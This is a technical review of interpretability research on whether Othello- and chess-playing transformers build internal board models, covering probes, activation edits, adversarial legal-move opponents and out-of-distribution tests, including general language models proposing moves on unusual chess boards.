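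The Othello network also recovers from a forced move more often than the shortest-path street-map networks do. With a 1% chance of a forced move at each turn, about 55% of games should have none, but 66% to 70% stayed legal. The network therefore legally completed perhaps a quarter to a third of the games with a forced move, although some of those forced moves came late, leaving few chances for an error.

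Random forced moves resemble the training data of the Othello network trained on random games, so they are not a distribution shift for it. Random detours were likewise barely a shift for the street-map network trained on random walks. Even the Othello network's least likely legal move is not very unusual, since the network has learned to give all legal moves similar probabilities. Its high scores show that it is very reliable on ordinary random games, but they don't show that it performs well on unfamiliar ones.

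### What expert games leave out

Championship games almost never include bad legal moves, so training on them doesn't teach a network to rank a legal blunder above an illegal move. They also rarely include the positions that follow blunders. As in the street-map test, failures after forced moves could therefore come from either a bundle of heuristics or an imperfect world model, which might lose track of the board or track it correctly but predict the next move badly.

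There is some evidence that poor tracking is part of the problem. Even on ordinary championship games, Li and colleagues' best probe for the championship network got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. Some of these errors may come from the probe, but a network that tracked so many squares incorrectly would make illegal moves without any shift.

A fair comparison would require training two networks on equal numbers of random and expert games, then testing both on each kind. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, came closer to this in chess. They started each game from an opening in the model's training data and had an opponent play random legal moves until the game ended or the model made an illegal move. When each model was trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of the test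 games, compared with 82% for the one trained on high-quality games.

With larger training sets, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for a model trained on 16 million human games. The human-game model did worse after unfamiliar openings, making an illegal move in 24% of games that began with 20 random moves and 50% of those that began with 60, but even the higher rate was below the random-game model's 67%. Training on random games therefore does not always produce a more reliable model, and the result of the Othello comparison is probably largely due to the small number of championship records.

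### Illegal moves over the course of a game

Cao and colleagues sorted illegal Othello moves into three classes:

- **Placement:** the square is already occupied.
- **Flanking:** the square is empty, but the move traps no enemy disc.
- **Turn:** the move would be legal if it were the other player's turn.

A placement error means that the network has mishandled which squares are occupied, the easiest part of the board to track. Turn errors would be likely just after a pass. Flanking errors could occur because the network has the wrong colour for a disc or lacks a rule for one line.

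Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games with the network trained on random games, sampling each move from the network's probabilities. They report that the probability of an illegal move reached 7.1% by move 58. According to the appendix, this is the cumulative probability that a game has included an illegal move by that point, although the main text describes it as the probability for the next move. A cumulative probability rises even if every move is equally likely to be illegal, so the figure doesn't show that the network becomes less reliable late in the game.

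An illegal move appeared in 11.5% of the generated games. That is about 0.2% per move, or 20 times the rate of illegal top choices that Li and colleagues reported, but the first rate counts randomly drawn moves and the second counts only the most probable ones. Suppose ten legal moves each have a probability of 9.9%, and the remaining 1% is spread over illegal moves. The top choice is legal, but a random draw will still pick an illegal move 1% of the time. The probability on illegal moves is the more sensitive measure, because it detects uncertainty even when the top choice is legal. But a network can encode the rules well and still leave a little probability on illegal moves, since removing the last traces takes a lot of training.

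The calculation also leaves out positions where the player to move had to pass. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network's top choice was illegal unusually often just after a pass, so these may be among the most informative positions to examine.

### What late errors would look like

If the network had a world model that was sometimes wrong, errors late in the game should involve discs that had flipped many times, and the illegal moves should often be legal on the incorrect board it represents. If it relied on heuristics, errors should cluster around rare lines, such as a long row of trapped discs along an edge, even when its internal board is correct. Move number should then matter little after controlling for which lines are present.

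On random games, the championship network's accuracy was worst in the middle of the game and then recovered, which is evidence against a simple build-up of tracking errors. But late positions are also easier in one way. When only two squares are empty and at least one is a legal move, a network that tracked only which squares were occupied could pick one of the two at random and be right at least half the time.

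The most direct test is to decode the network's internal board at each illegal move and check whether the move would be legal there. Nobody appears to have published this test for late Othello errors, but Balogh and Jelasity did it in chess, using games in which an opponent tried to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. The share of illegal moves that were legal on the decoded board was 39% for the model trained on 500,000 random games and 14% for the model trained on 10 million. Most of the second model's illegal moves therefore did not come from a mistake that the probe could detect. However, the probe read only the last layer, and the model may have based its move on the board as represented in an earlier layer.

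### After an inserted illegal move

Cao and colleagues also took legal games and replaced one move between moves 10 and 34 with an illegal one. No training game contained such a move, and the rules do not define the board that results. Neither account makes a definite prediction about what the network will do next.

The network's activations nevertheless contain information about whether a move is legal. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. The distance between the activations before and after a move also gave some indication without any labels. When one illegal and one legal move were chosen at random, the activations changed less after the illegal move 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 76% for flanking violations and 60% for placement violations.

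A likely reason is that a legal move always flips at least one disc and an illegal move flips none, so less of the internal board has to change after an illegal move. This explanation would fit both a general update procedure and a set of flipping rules that didn't apply. Comparing illegal moves only with legal moves that flip a single disc would show whether the network responds to illegality or just to the number of flips.

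In a further test, the network generated its own moves after the replacement. Eight moves later, its activations were about equally far from those of the original game whether the replacement was legal or illegal. The illegal move therefore caused no more lasting disruption than a legal one. This does not show that the network recovered the correct board, because no board is correct after an illegal move.

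### Networks trained on several rule sets

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of the game and trained new networks on the results. Each of their games has a starting board, an update rule that changes the discs and a rule that says which moves are legal. The update rule corresponds to state tracking and the legality rule to rule application. They compared ordinary Othello with three variants:

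- **NoMidFlip** has the same legality rule, but when a line of discs is trapped, only the two outermost ones flip.
- **DelFlank** starts from a different board, removes trapped discs and allows a move next to any disc of the player's own colour.
- **Iago** is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

Each network was the size of Othello-GPT and trained on either 20 million games of one variant or 20 million games of each of two variants. All the networks came close to the best possible predictions, and those trained on two variants did only slightly worse than those trained on one.

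The networks used a similar internal board across games. Editing the board for NoMidFlip or DelFlank worked almost as well with a probe trained on ordinary Othello as with one trained on that variant. The probes for Iago and ordinary Othello pointed in unrelated directions, but a single rotation of the activations aligned them. When Chawla and colleagues fed the network an ordinary game and applied such a rotation partway through, the network predicted the right Iago moves almost perfectly. Because the same token meant a different square in each of these two games, this result is hard to explain with rules tied directly to particular tokens, though rules that work on the internal board could still transfer.

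Some sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced most of this weighting to a small set of components in layers 4 and 5. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the unmodified network gave 48% of the probability to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A shared board representation with a small switch for the rules is more compact than two unrelated sets of heuristics, but the study does not show how the network computes the board.

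DelFlank provides a real distribution shift, because a random DelFlank game soon includes a move that ordinary Othello forbids. Of 20 million training games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, but a full model of DelFlank could still follow it because every move is legal there too.

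On these sequences, the network largely stopped representing the DelFlank board. A layer-5 probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while accuracy for the DelFlank board fell to about 67%. Pushing the layer-2 activations towards DelFlank raised that figure to 77%, so the network could still recover part of the board. Dropping the DelFlank board was sensible because it almost never helped predict the next move. However, a network can therefore have an accurate board for typical DelFlank games and lose it on legal games that were improbable in training.

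## Editing the model's internal board, including into unreachable positions

Some Othello boards can't arise in any legal game. Researchers test Othello-GPT on them by feeding it an ordinary game and then changing its internal board partway through the computation.

Suppose Black opens at C4, which flips D4 to black. White can then reply at C3, C5 or E3. A researcher now edits the network's activations so that D4 is white again. No game can reach this board, because a board with five discs occurs only after the first move, which always leaves Black with four discs, and here Black has three. The rules still determine White's legal moves, which are B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4. If the network uses its internal board to predict moves, it should drop C3 and add B4, D6 and F4, even though its input is still C4.

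### How the edit works

Li and colleagues edited the internal board as follows:

1. The network reads a partial game and computes its activations up to a chosen layer.
2. A probe decodes the board from x, the activations at the most recent move. The researcher chooses a target board B′ that differs in one square.
3. The researcher changes x in small steps until the probe decodes B′.
4. The network computes the next layer from the edited activations, and the researcher repeats step 3 there, continuing to the last layer.

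Each small step in the third stage is

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's output, L is the cross-entropy loss between that output and the target board, and α is the step size. Training a probe uses the same loss but adjusts the probe and leaves the activations alone.

Unless the edit is repeated in later layers, information from earlier moves can undo it. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and later layers stopped reversing the change only after further edits. Editing the last five of the eight layers worked best. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that the network may partly repair its own computation after an edit, as some language models do.

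Repeated edits override these corrections, so they test how the network gets its moves from a board, not whether it would maintain an altered board on its own.

### Results in Othello

If the target board has N legal moves, the researchers compare them with the network's N most probable moves. They count an error for every illegal move on the network's list and every legal move missing from it. Because both lists have N moves, these errors always come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of cases contained any error. The last column of the table applies this calculation to each result.

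| Edit | Source | Errors without edit | Errors with edit | Cases with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 | at most 6% |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 | at most 3% |
| Flip a disc, linear edit | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 | at most 5% |
| Erase a disc, linear edit | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 | at most 1% |
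| Linear edit after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 | at most 6% |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 | at most 24% |

Li and colleagues used 1,000 reachable boards (the "natural" subset) and 1,000 unreachable boards (the "unnatural" subset). The network did at least as well on the unreachable boards, which is strong evidence against a readout that works like a lookup table with one entry for each familiar board.

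The erasing result is striking because no square is played twice in an Othello game, so a network that relied directly on the tokens could learn never to propose a square already played. But erasing a disc can make its square a legal move on the edited board. Unless such cases were very rare, the edited board must usually have affected the network's predictions more than the tokens did.

The last row comes from a different edit. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the activations that marks the discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracted it for one of those discs. The network's moves then mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped. The network therefore seems to use information about how the board has just changed, although this edit worked less well than changing the disc's colour directly.

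Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a particular move. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the move's predicted probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert moves depend on strategy as well as the rules.

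Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, later built a probe that combines one vector for a square with another for its contents. Edits with either this probe or ordinary linear probes brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

Lee and colleagues accepted only target boards they considered legal, meaning that no group of discs was cut off from the rest. The board with D4 turned white would pass this check although no game reaches it, so their test may also have included some unreachable boards. They tried ten edit strengths for each edited square in every test case. If they kept the best result each time, their near-zero error rate shows that a well-chosen edit can work, but it doesn't measure how reliably an edit of fixed strength works.

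An edit can also succeed without exactly matching the network's own representation. Chawla and colleagues made successful DelFlank edits with a probe trained on ordinary Othello, even though its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 to those of the correct probe (identical directions score 1). They added large vectors at all eight layers, which may have helped the imprecise edits succeed.

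### Removing chess pieces

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) applied linear edits to networks trained on 16 million human chess games. According to Karvonen, earlier attempts to edit the championship Othello network had worked poorly, possibly because it was trained on so few games.

Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on its square, leaving the written game unchanged. The network then generated five moves for each of 5,000 positions. Most of these altered boards could probably arise in some other game, so this was not mainly a test of unreachable positions.

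| Network | Legal on altered board | Legal on real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 16 layers, unedited | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 41.0% | 99.8% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less informative than it looks, because an edit that only stopped the network from moving the deleted piece would also score well. Most of the network's other moves would still be legal.

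The figures for the real board are better evidence. If 92.0% of the edited network's moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the real one, at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. These are mostly moves onto or through the square that the deleted piece had occupied. Blocking the deleted piece's moves would not produce them, so the network must also have treated the square as empty at least some of the time.

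Some of the remaining failures came from the edit itself. Deleting one pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for a suitable edit strength for each move separately, about 98% of moves were legal on the altered board.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the deletion test about 500,000 times with a 12-layer chess network. They measured the total probability the network assigned to legal continuations, rather than sampling moves. Continuations that were legal on the altered board received 88.8% of the probability after a linear edit, compared with 41.0% without the edit. The baseline is low because the network typically assigns about 60% of the probability to its most likely move, which becomes impossible when the piece is deleted.

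Davis and colleagues' controls show that the direction of the edit matters. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. They also added the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game, which put only 62.0% of the probability on continuations legal in the later position. But they added these activations without removing the existing ones, so the network received a mixture of two boards.

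One of their examples is harder to explain as a block on a single piece. After 1.e4 d5, the network put 75.8% probability on White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues then moved two black pawns on the internal board, from d5 back to d7 and from e7 to e5, leaving the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network now gave moves by that pawn almost no probability and put 76% on moving the d2 pawn. The edit changed only Black's pawns, so its effect on White's pawn must have come through the network's use of the board.

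Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. In the same chess network, these edits raised legal probability only slightly above the 41.0% baseline. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network has no internal board or doesn't use it, because the researcher may have used the wrong vectors.

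The right edit strength also depends on the length of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer, or the network's output may stop making sense. Comparing early and late positions at one fixed strength could therefore make a badly scaled edit look like a weakness in the network.

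### When the probed board and the move disagree

Balogh and Jelasity reached a much less favorable conclusion about chess. They trained 24 networks with 12 layers each and compared each network's moves with the board that a linear probe decoded from it. They concluded that in most of these networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the next move, and gave four main reasons.

In the first test, an opponent chose legal moves that made the decoded board as wrong as possible. Against most networks, this attack succeeded less often than random legal moves. But the success rates also count cases where the network wrongly predicted that the game had ended. If only illegal moves count, the attack did better than random moves against 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. This comparison is also imperfect, because a wrongly predicted ending stops the game before an illegal move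 can occur. The attack results therefore suggest at most a weak connection between the decoded board and the network's predictions, but don't rule one out.

Second, in 22 of the 24 networks, most of the illegal moves the attack caused were also illegal on the decoded board, so errors in that board don't explain them. The share that would have been legal on that board ranged from 2% to 58% and was usually lower for networks trained on more data.

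Third, they calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the probe's board, and the direction that would improve the next-move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with average cosine similarities between 0 and 0.034. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about ±0.036, so the two tasks appear unrelated.

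Training a network to represent the board in a form that a probe can read barely improved its play. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, this raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 60% to 95%, but the legal-move rate fell slightly, from 96.3% to 96.1%.

### Why the layer matters

Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts its activations into probabilities, so no later layer could use the board to determine legal moves. The directions for the two tasks could therefore be perpendicular there even if the network relied heavily on its board in earlier layers.

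Karvonen's single-layer edits to the 8-layer network support this explanation. Without an edit, 41.0% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Legal on altered board | Change from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
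| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing the fifth layer alone was nearly as effective as editing several layers, but editing the last layer had almost no effect. The same network can therefore appear to use its board or not, depending on which layer the researcher edits. The very low scores for the first two layers probably reflect damage from the edit, since the network has hardly begun to compute the board there.

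Edits show that changing the internal board can change the move, whereas Balogh and Jelasity asked whether wrong boards cause the illegal moves a network makes without any edit. A network could use its board and still make most of its errors because it lacks a rule for some positions, so the two sets of results are compatible.

The extra-training result is harder to explain by the choice of layer, because that training could have changed every layer. The original network may already have had a good board in its middle layers that the last-layer probe could not read. Or the network may have learned to compute a second board for the probe, separate from the information it used to choose moves. Probing the middle layers before and after the extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

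A more direct test would combine the two methods. At each illegal move, a researcher could decode the board from a middle layer and edit any wrong squares to match the real position. If the network then made a legal move, a tracking error probably caused the failure. If the decoded board was already right, the network more likely misapplied the rules. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with the Manhattan network. They strengthened the signal for the taxi's correct position, which prevented some of the network's failures.

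### What an unreachable board can show

The Othello edits are good evidence for the middle claim, that the network uses its internal board to choose moves. They are much weaker evidence about whether it does so with one compact procedure, because a complete set of line rules that responded to the internal board would pass the same test.

Singh and colleagues found that much of Othello-GPT can work this way. Across whole layers, they replaced the outputs of neurons that fitted a simple rule with the outputs of the corresponding decision trees. The network's predictions remained highly accurate, but removing those neurons instead caused a sharp drop in accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees fitted the neurons about equally well whether their input was the real board or the board decoded by the probes. Editing the internal board would change the input to such rules, which would then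 produce the right moves for the edited board.

An unreachable board can also be made up of familiar lines. Turning D4 white, for example, makes the board impossible to reach, but each line on it is still ordinary. B4 is legal because a single black disc at C4 lies between it and the white disc at D4, a pattern that must be common in random games. Flipping one disc in a normal position will usually create other familiar lines, so the heuristic account predicts success on most of these boards too.

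The editing experiments also leave the update rule largely untested, because they test only the next move. A world model should apply a further move to the altered board and flip the discs trapped there. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the network could still recover the real board from the earlier moves. Cao and colleagues could decode whether a move had broken the rules, but left open whether editing that information would change what the network does.

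Edits could distinguish between the two accounts if they created a line that never appeared in training. A researcher could train a network only on games in which no player ever has the chance to trap six discs along the top edge, but which include the same capture along the other three edges. The chance itself would have to be absent, because if players had it and never took it, the network might learn that the move is illegal. After training, the researcher could edit the internal board to contain the missing line. Only a general routine for checking lines should then find the legal move along the top edge.

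## Chess positions and games outside the training data

Two studies of chess-playing transformers reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, largely because they gave their models different inputs and counted failures differently. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that their model nearly always made legal moves on boards unlike any in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models and concluded that none had learned the rules soundly, because an opponent that made only legal moves could lead them into breaking a rule.

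### Given boards and tracked boards

The model of Mészáros and colleagues reads each position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the pieces on every row of the board. FEN also records whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available and whether a pawn can be captured en passant. Because FEN supplies nearly the whole state of the game, the model doesn't need to track the state and only has to apply the rules and pick a good move.

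Balogh and Jelasity's models receive only a list of moves, each written as a start and end square, such as "e2e4". They must infer the position from this list before they can apply the rules, so an illegal move can come from an error in either step.

Two rules cause many of the errors in both studies. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack at once. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to attack.

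### Boards that the training data left out

Mészáros and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from online games. The label for each position was the best move according to Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as two queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

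| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with the removed piece sets | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
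| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model clearly does not need to have seen a particular set of pieces before. Mészáros and colleagues argue that it has captured more of the game's structure than statistical pattern matching would. But a second queen moves exactly like the first, along lines that are already familiar, so a bundle of heuristics with a rule for each piece on each line of squares would also pass most of these tests.

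The results on starting positions are weaker evidence than they look. The chess variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row and leaves the pawns in place, so any ordinary pawn move is legal on the first turn. A program that always moved a pawn would therefore have scored 100%. The model moved a pawn in 851 of the 959 positions. In the other 108, where legality depended on how the pieces were arranged, it made 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves.

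The crowded boards contain both kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights, with White to move. Since Black has only a king, White cannot be in check or have a pinned piece. The model's illegal moves on 9.8% of these boards must therefore break simpler rules, perhaps by landing on one of White's own pieces. A general procedure for checking moves should work regardless of the number of knights. These errors are some evidence that the model's rules depend on familiar arrangements, although a world model that represented crowded boards incorrectly would also make them.

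The model made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all caused by pins. A pinned piece was present in 342 of the puzzles, so the model failed in 1.2% of those and in none of the rest. If the failures were unrelated to pins, the chance of all four falling among the 342 would be about 1.4%. Pins may be harder for the model than the 1.2% failure rate suggests, because in many of the puzzles with pins it probably had no reason to move the pinned piece.

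Tracking errors can't explain these failures, since the model was given the board. In one case, Black's queen move would have delivered checkmate, but it was illegal because it exposed Black's own king to White's queen. A bundle of heuristics might make this error if those favoring checkmate outweighed those against moving a pinned piece. An imperfect world model could make the same error, because training on the best move alone doesn't distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. A better test would keep the checkmating move the same and vary the direction and length of the pin. Failures only on rare combinations of direction and length would favor the heuristic account, in which separate rules cover different pins.

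Success on a given board also depends heavily on the training data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small models on FEN positions and tested them on checkmate puzzles. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, but one trained on about 55,000 positions from games between chess engines did so only 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the gap to the type of position. However, the second model had about 1/240 as many positions and saw each one thousands of times, so it may have memorised them.

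Good play transferred less well than legal play. Mészáros and colleagues entered their model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, where it scored 61% of the points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it scored 15% against a version of Stockfish built for chess variants. Black wins at Horde by capturing all of White's pieces, and the model did better as Black, winning 76 of 250 games, than as White, winning 31 of 250. Mészáros and colleagues say it learned that captures are good in Horde, but captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so a preference for captures learned there would be enough to explain the result.

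On the website Lichess, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). The researchers suggest that human players also play worse when they can't use memorised openings. But the two ratings are hard to compare because Lichess rates each variant separately, and 57% of the model's opponents were human in Chess960, versus 14% in standard chess.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

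Balogh and Jelasity used six training sets: 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between chess engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They trained four models on each set. Two learned to predict the next token. The other two learned from all legal moves at once, spreading probability equally over the squares with a movable piece and then over the squares the chosen piece could reach. One model in each pair also learned to represent the board in a form a probe could read, but this extra training made little difference.

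On new games of the kind they had trained on, the models with the three largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had each model play Black in 1,000 games, each starting with ten moves from its training data. White always played legally but chose its moves in one of five ways:

- at random
- by playing the move that the model itself would choose for White, or another if that was illegal
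- by playing the legal move that the model considered least likely, as in the detour test
- by making the board that a probe decoded from the model as wrong as possible
- by trying every legal move and choosing the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

The last method, an illegal-move search, was by far the strongest. It succeeded in at least 97% of games against all 12 models trained on random games. It was less successful mainly against the next-token models trained on large sets of engine or human games, such as the Lichess model, which failed in about 39% of games.

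These failure totals also include games that the model wrongly declared over. Against the illegal-move search, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed 97% of the time, but only 45% of games ended with an identified illegal move and 50% with a false ending. A false ending also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model has learned how the pieces move.

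### How many failures are ordinary noise

Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake. If it makes an illegal move with the same probability s on every turn, the chance of at least one in n turns is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.15%, the formula gives about 4% over 25 turns and 9% over 66. The table applies it to games against the random opponent. For each model, s comes from its ordinary games, and n is half the average length of its games against the random opponent, because the model makes only half the moves.

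| Training games | Training method | s | n | Illegal move expected | Illegal move observed | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | Next token | 0.14% | 53 | 7% | 9% | 67% |
| 10 million random | All legal moves | 0.15% | 66 | 9% | 6% | 87% |
| 8 million engine | Next token | 0.23% | 26 | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| 8 million engine | All legal moves | 0.09% | 65 | 6% | 18% | 91% |
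| 16 million human | Next token | 0.15% | 25 | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| 16 million human | All legal moves | 0.02% | 66 | 1% | 15% | 91% |

A random opponent is hardly a distribution shift for the two models trained on random games, and they make about as many illegal moves as expected from their ordinary error rates. The next-token model trained on human games also stays close to its expected rate. Its games are short, presumably because it soon checkmates the random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such models seem sound because their own good moves keep returning the game to familiar positions.

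The model trained on all legal moves in human games supports this explanation. It has no preference for good moves, so its games against a random opponent differ greatly from human play. It makes an illegal move in about 11 times as many games as expected, far more than noise would explain. However, these games are also much longer than most human games, so unfamiliar positions may not be the only cause.

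A similar calculation shows that the illegal-move search could often succeed even if a model's errors were rare and scattered at random, which makes its success less alarming. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the search examines the model's reply to each of them. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the search had about 25 turns, so it could examine some 750 positions. If the model made errors in a random 0.14% of positions, the search would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Its high success rate proves that the model is not sound, but doesn't show that the errors have a common cause. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the search worked when the models chose at random among their four most probable tokens, which suggests that it finds positions where the model is generally unsure, not just single unlucky outputs.

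The same formula narrows the gap between the two studies, because the model of Mészáros and colleagues would look much less reliable if its errors were counted by game instead of by move. In full games, it made legal moves 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 3%, 23% and 81% of games in which it had 40 turns.

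Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the failures by type. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly points to a wrong board. But one of the most common errors for every model was choosing a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it was blocked or couldn't end a check. This error can come from a wrong board or a misapplied rule. The model that was given the board still made pin errors, which shows that misapplied rules alone can cause some of these failures.

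### Unfamiliar openings

Balogh and Jelasity tested the Lichess model further from its training data by starting its games with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, split evenly between the two sides. The table shows how often the next-token model failed after these openings.

| White's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
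| The model's own choice | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Least likely | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Illegal-move search | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

The increase against a random opponent is well beyond noise. If the model had about 25 turns after 20 random moves, as it did after a familiar opening, a 24% failure rate would require an error rate of about 1.1% per turn, seven times its ordinary rate of illegal moves. The only exception is when White plays the model's own choices. After familiar openings, most failures when White played this way were false endings. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, so the model may have been reproducing these early endings.

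Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model does not capture the true rules by which positions change. The results are also consistent with a model that has learned the rules but loses track of the pieces after improbable moves. The Manhattan network has an accurate map but loses track of its position in a similar way. Longer openings also bring the game closer to 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, where these models fail for another reason. The increase in errors after only 20 random moves is therefore the best evidence that unfamiliar play itself causes them.

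To measure how much error state tracking adds, researchers could train two copies of the same network on the same positions, one from FEN and the other from the moves that led to them. They would then compare the two error rates after a random opening. Existing studies can't be used for this comparison because their models differ in size, training data and training goal.

Random openings may also change the skill level a model imitates. Karvonen had models trained on human games play Stockfish at its weakest level, counting a draw as half a win. After 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the 8-layer model's from 49.6% to 15.7%. A probe for player strength classified 99.4% of games with such openings as played by weak players. The models may therefore have been predicting the bad moves a weak player would make.

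Karvonen tested this by adding a "skill vector", the difference between the models' average activations in games by strong and weak players. After random openings, the vector raised the models' win rates to 43.2% and 31.3%, recovering about half of the loss. In normal games, it added only three to five percentage points. Much of the decline therefore came from a change in what the models predicted rather than an inability to play the positions.

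This explanation works less well for illegal moves, because even weak players can't make them on Lichess. Karvonen did not report how often the models made illegal moves after random openings.

### Games longer than 150 moves

Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from their training data, counting both players' moves. Many models became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length. This probably explains most of the failures that were neither illegal moves nor false endings. For example, the Lichess model trained on all legal moves failed in 91% of games against the random opponent, but only 15% ended with an identified illegal move and 2% with a false ending. Its games lasted 132 moves on average, not counting the ten-move opening, so many must have reached the limit.

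Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models do not use an abstract board independent of the length of the game. But their main models, based on GPT-2, add a different learned vector to the input at each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game were never trained, so they could disrupt any computation, including one that had tracked the board perfectly up to that point.

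Models trained with the LLaMA design, which encodes the distance between tokens instead of giving each place in the sequence its own vector, also did worse after 150 moves. But some of them, especially those trained on all legal moves, could continue to play legally. The collapse therefore seems to depend partly on how the network represents a token's place in the sequence. It doesn't show whether the network has a world model or a bundle of heuristics, because either would have to work with the same unfamiliar input. It would be more informative to train GPT-2 models on ordinary games that start at different places in the sequence, so that the vectors for later places are trained too, and then test the models on longer games.

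### General language models on unusual boards

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on 1,500 positions in FEN. A third were openings that had appeared in at least 1,000 games between strong players. Another third were reached by ten random moves from each side, and the rest were made by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The table shows how often each model proposed an illegal move.

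| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Claude's rate of 72.0% is partly due to a limit on answer length, which it reached on 40% of the random boards. Excluding those answers, its rate was 54.3%. The newest of these models dates from February 2026, so the exact rates are already out of date.

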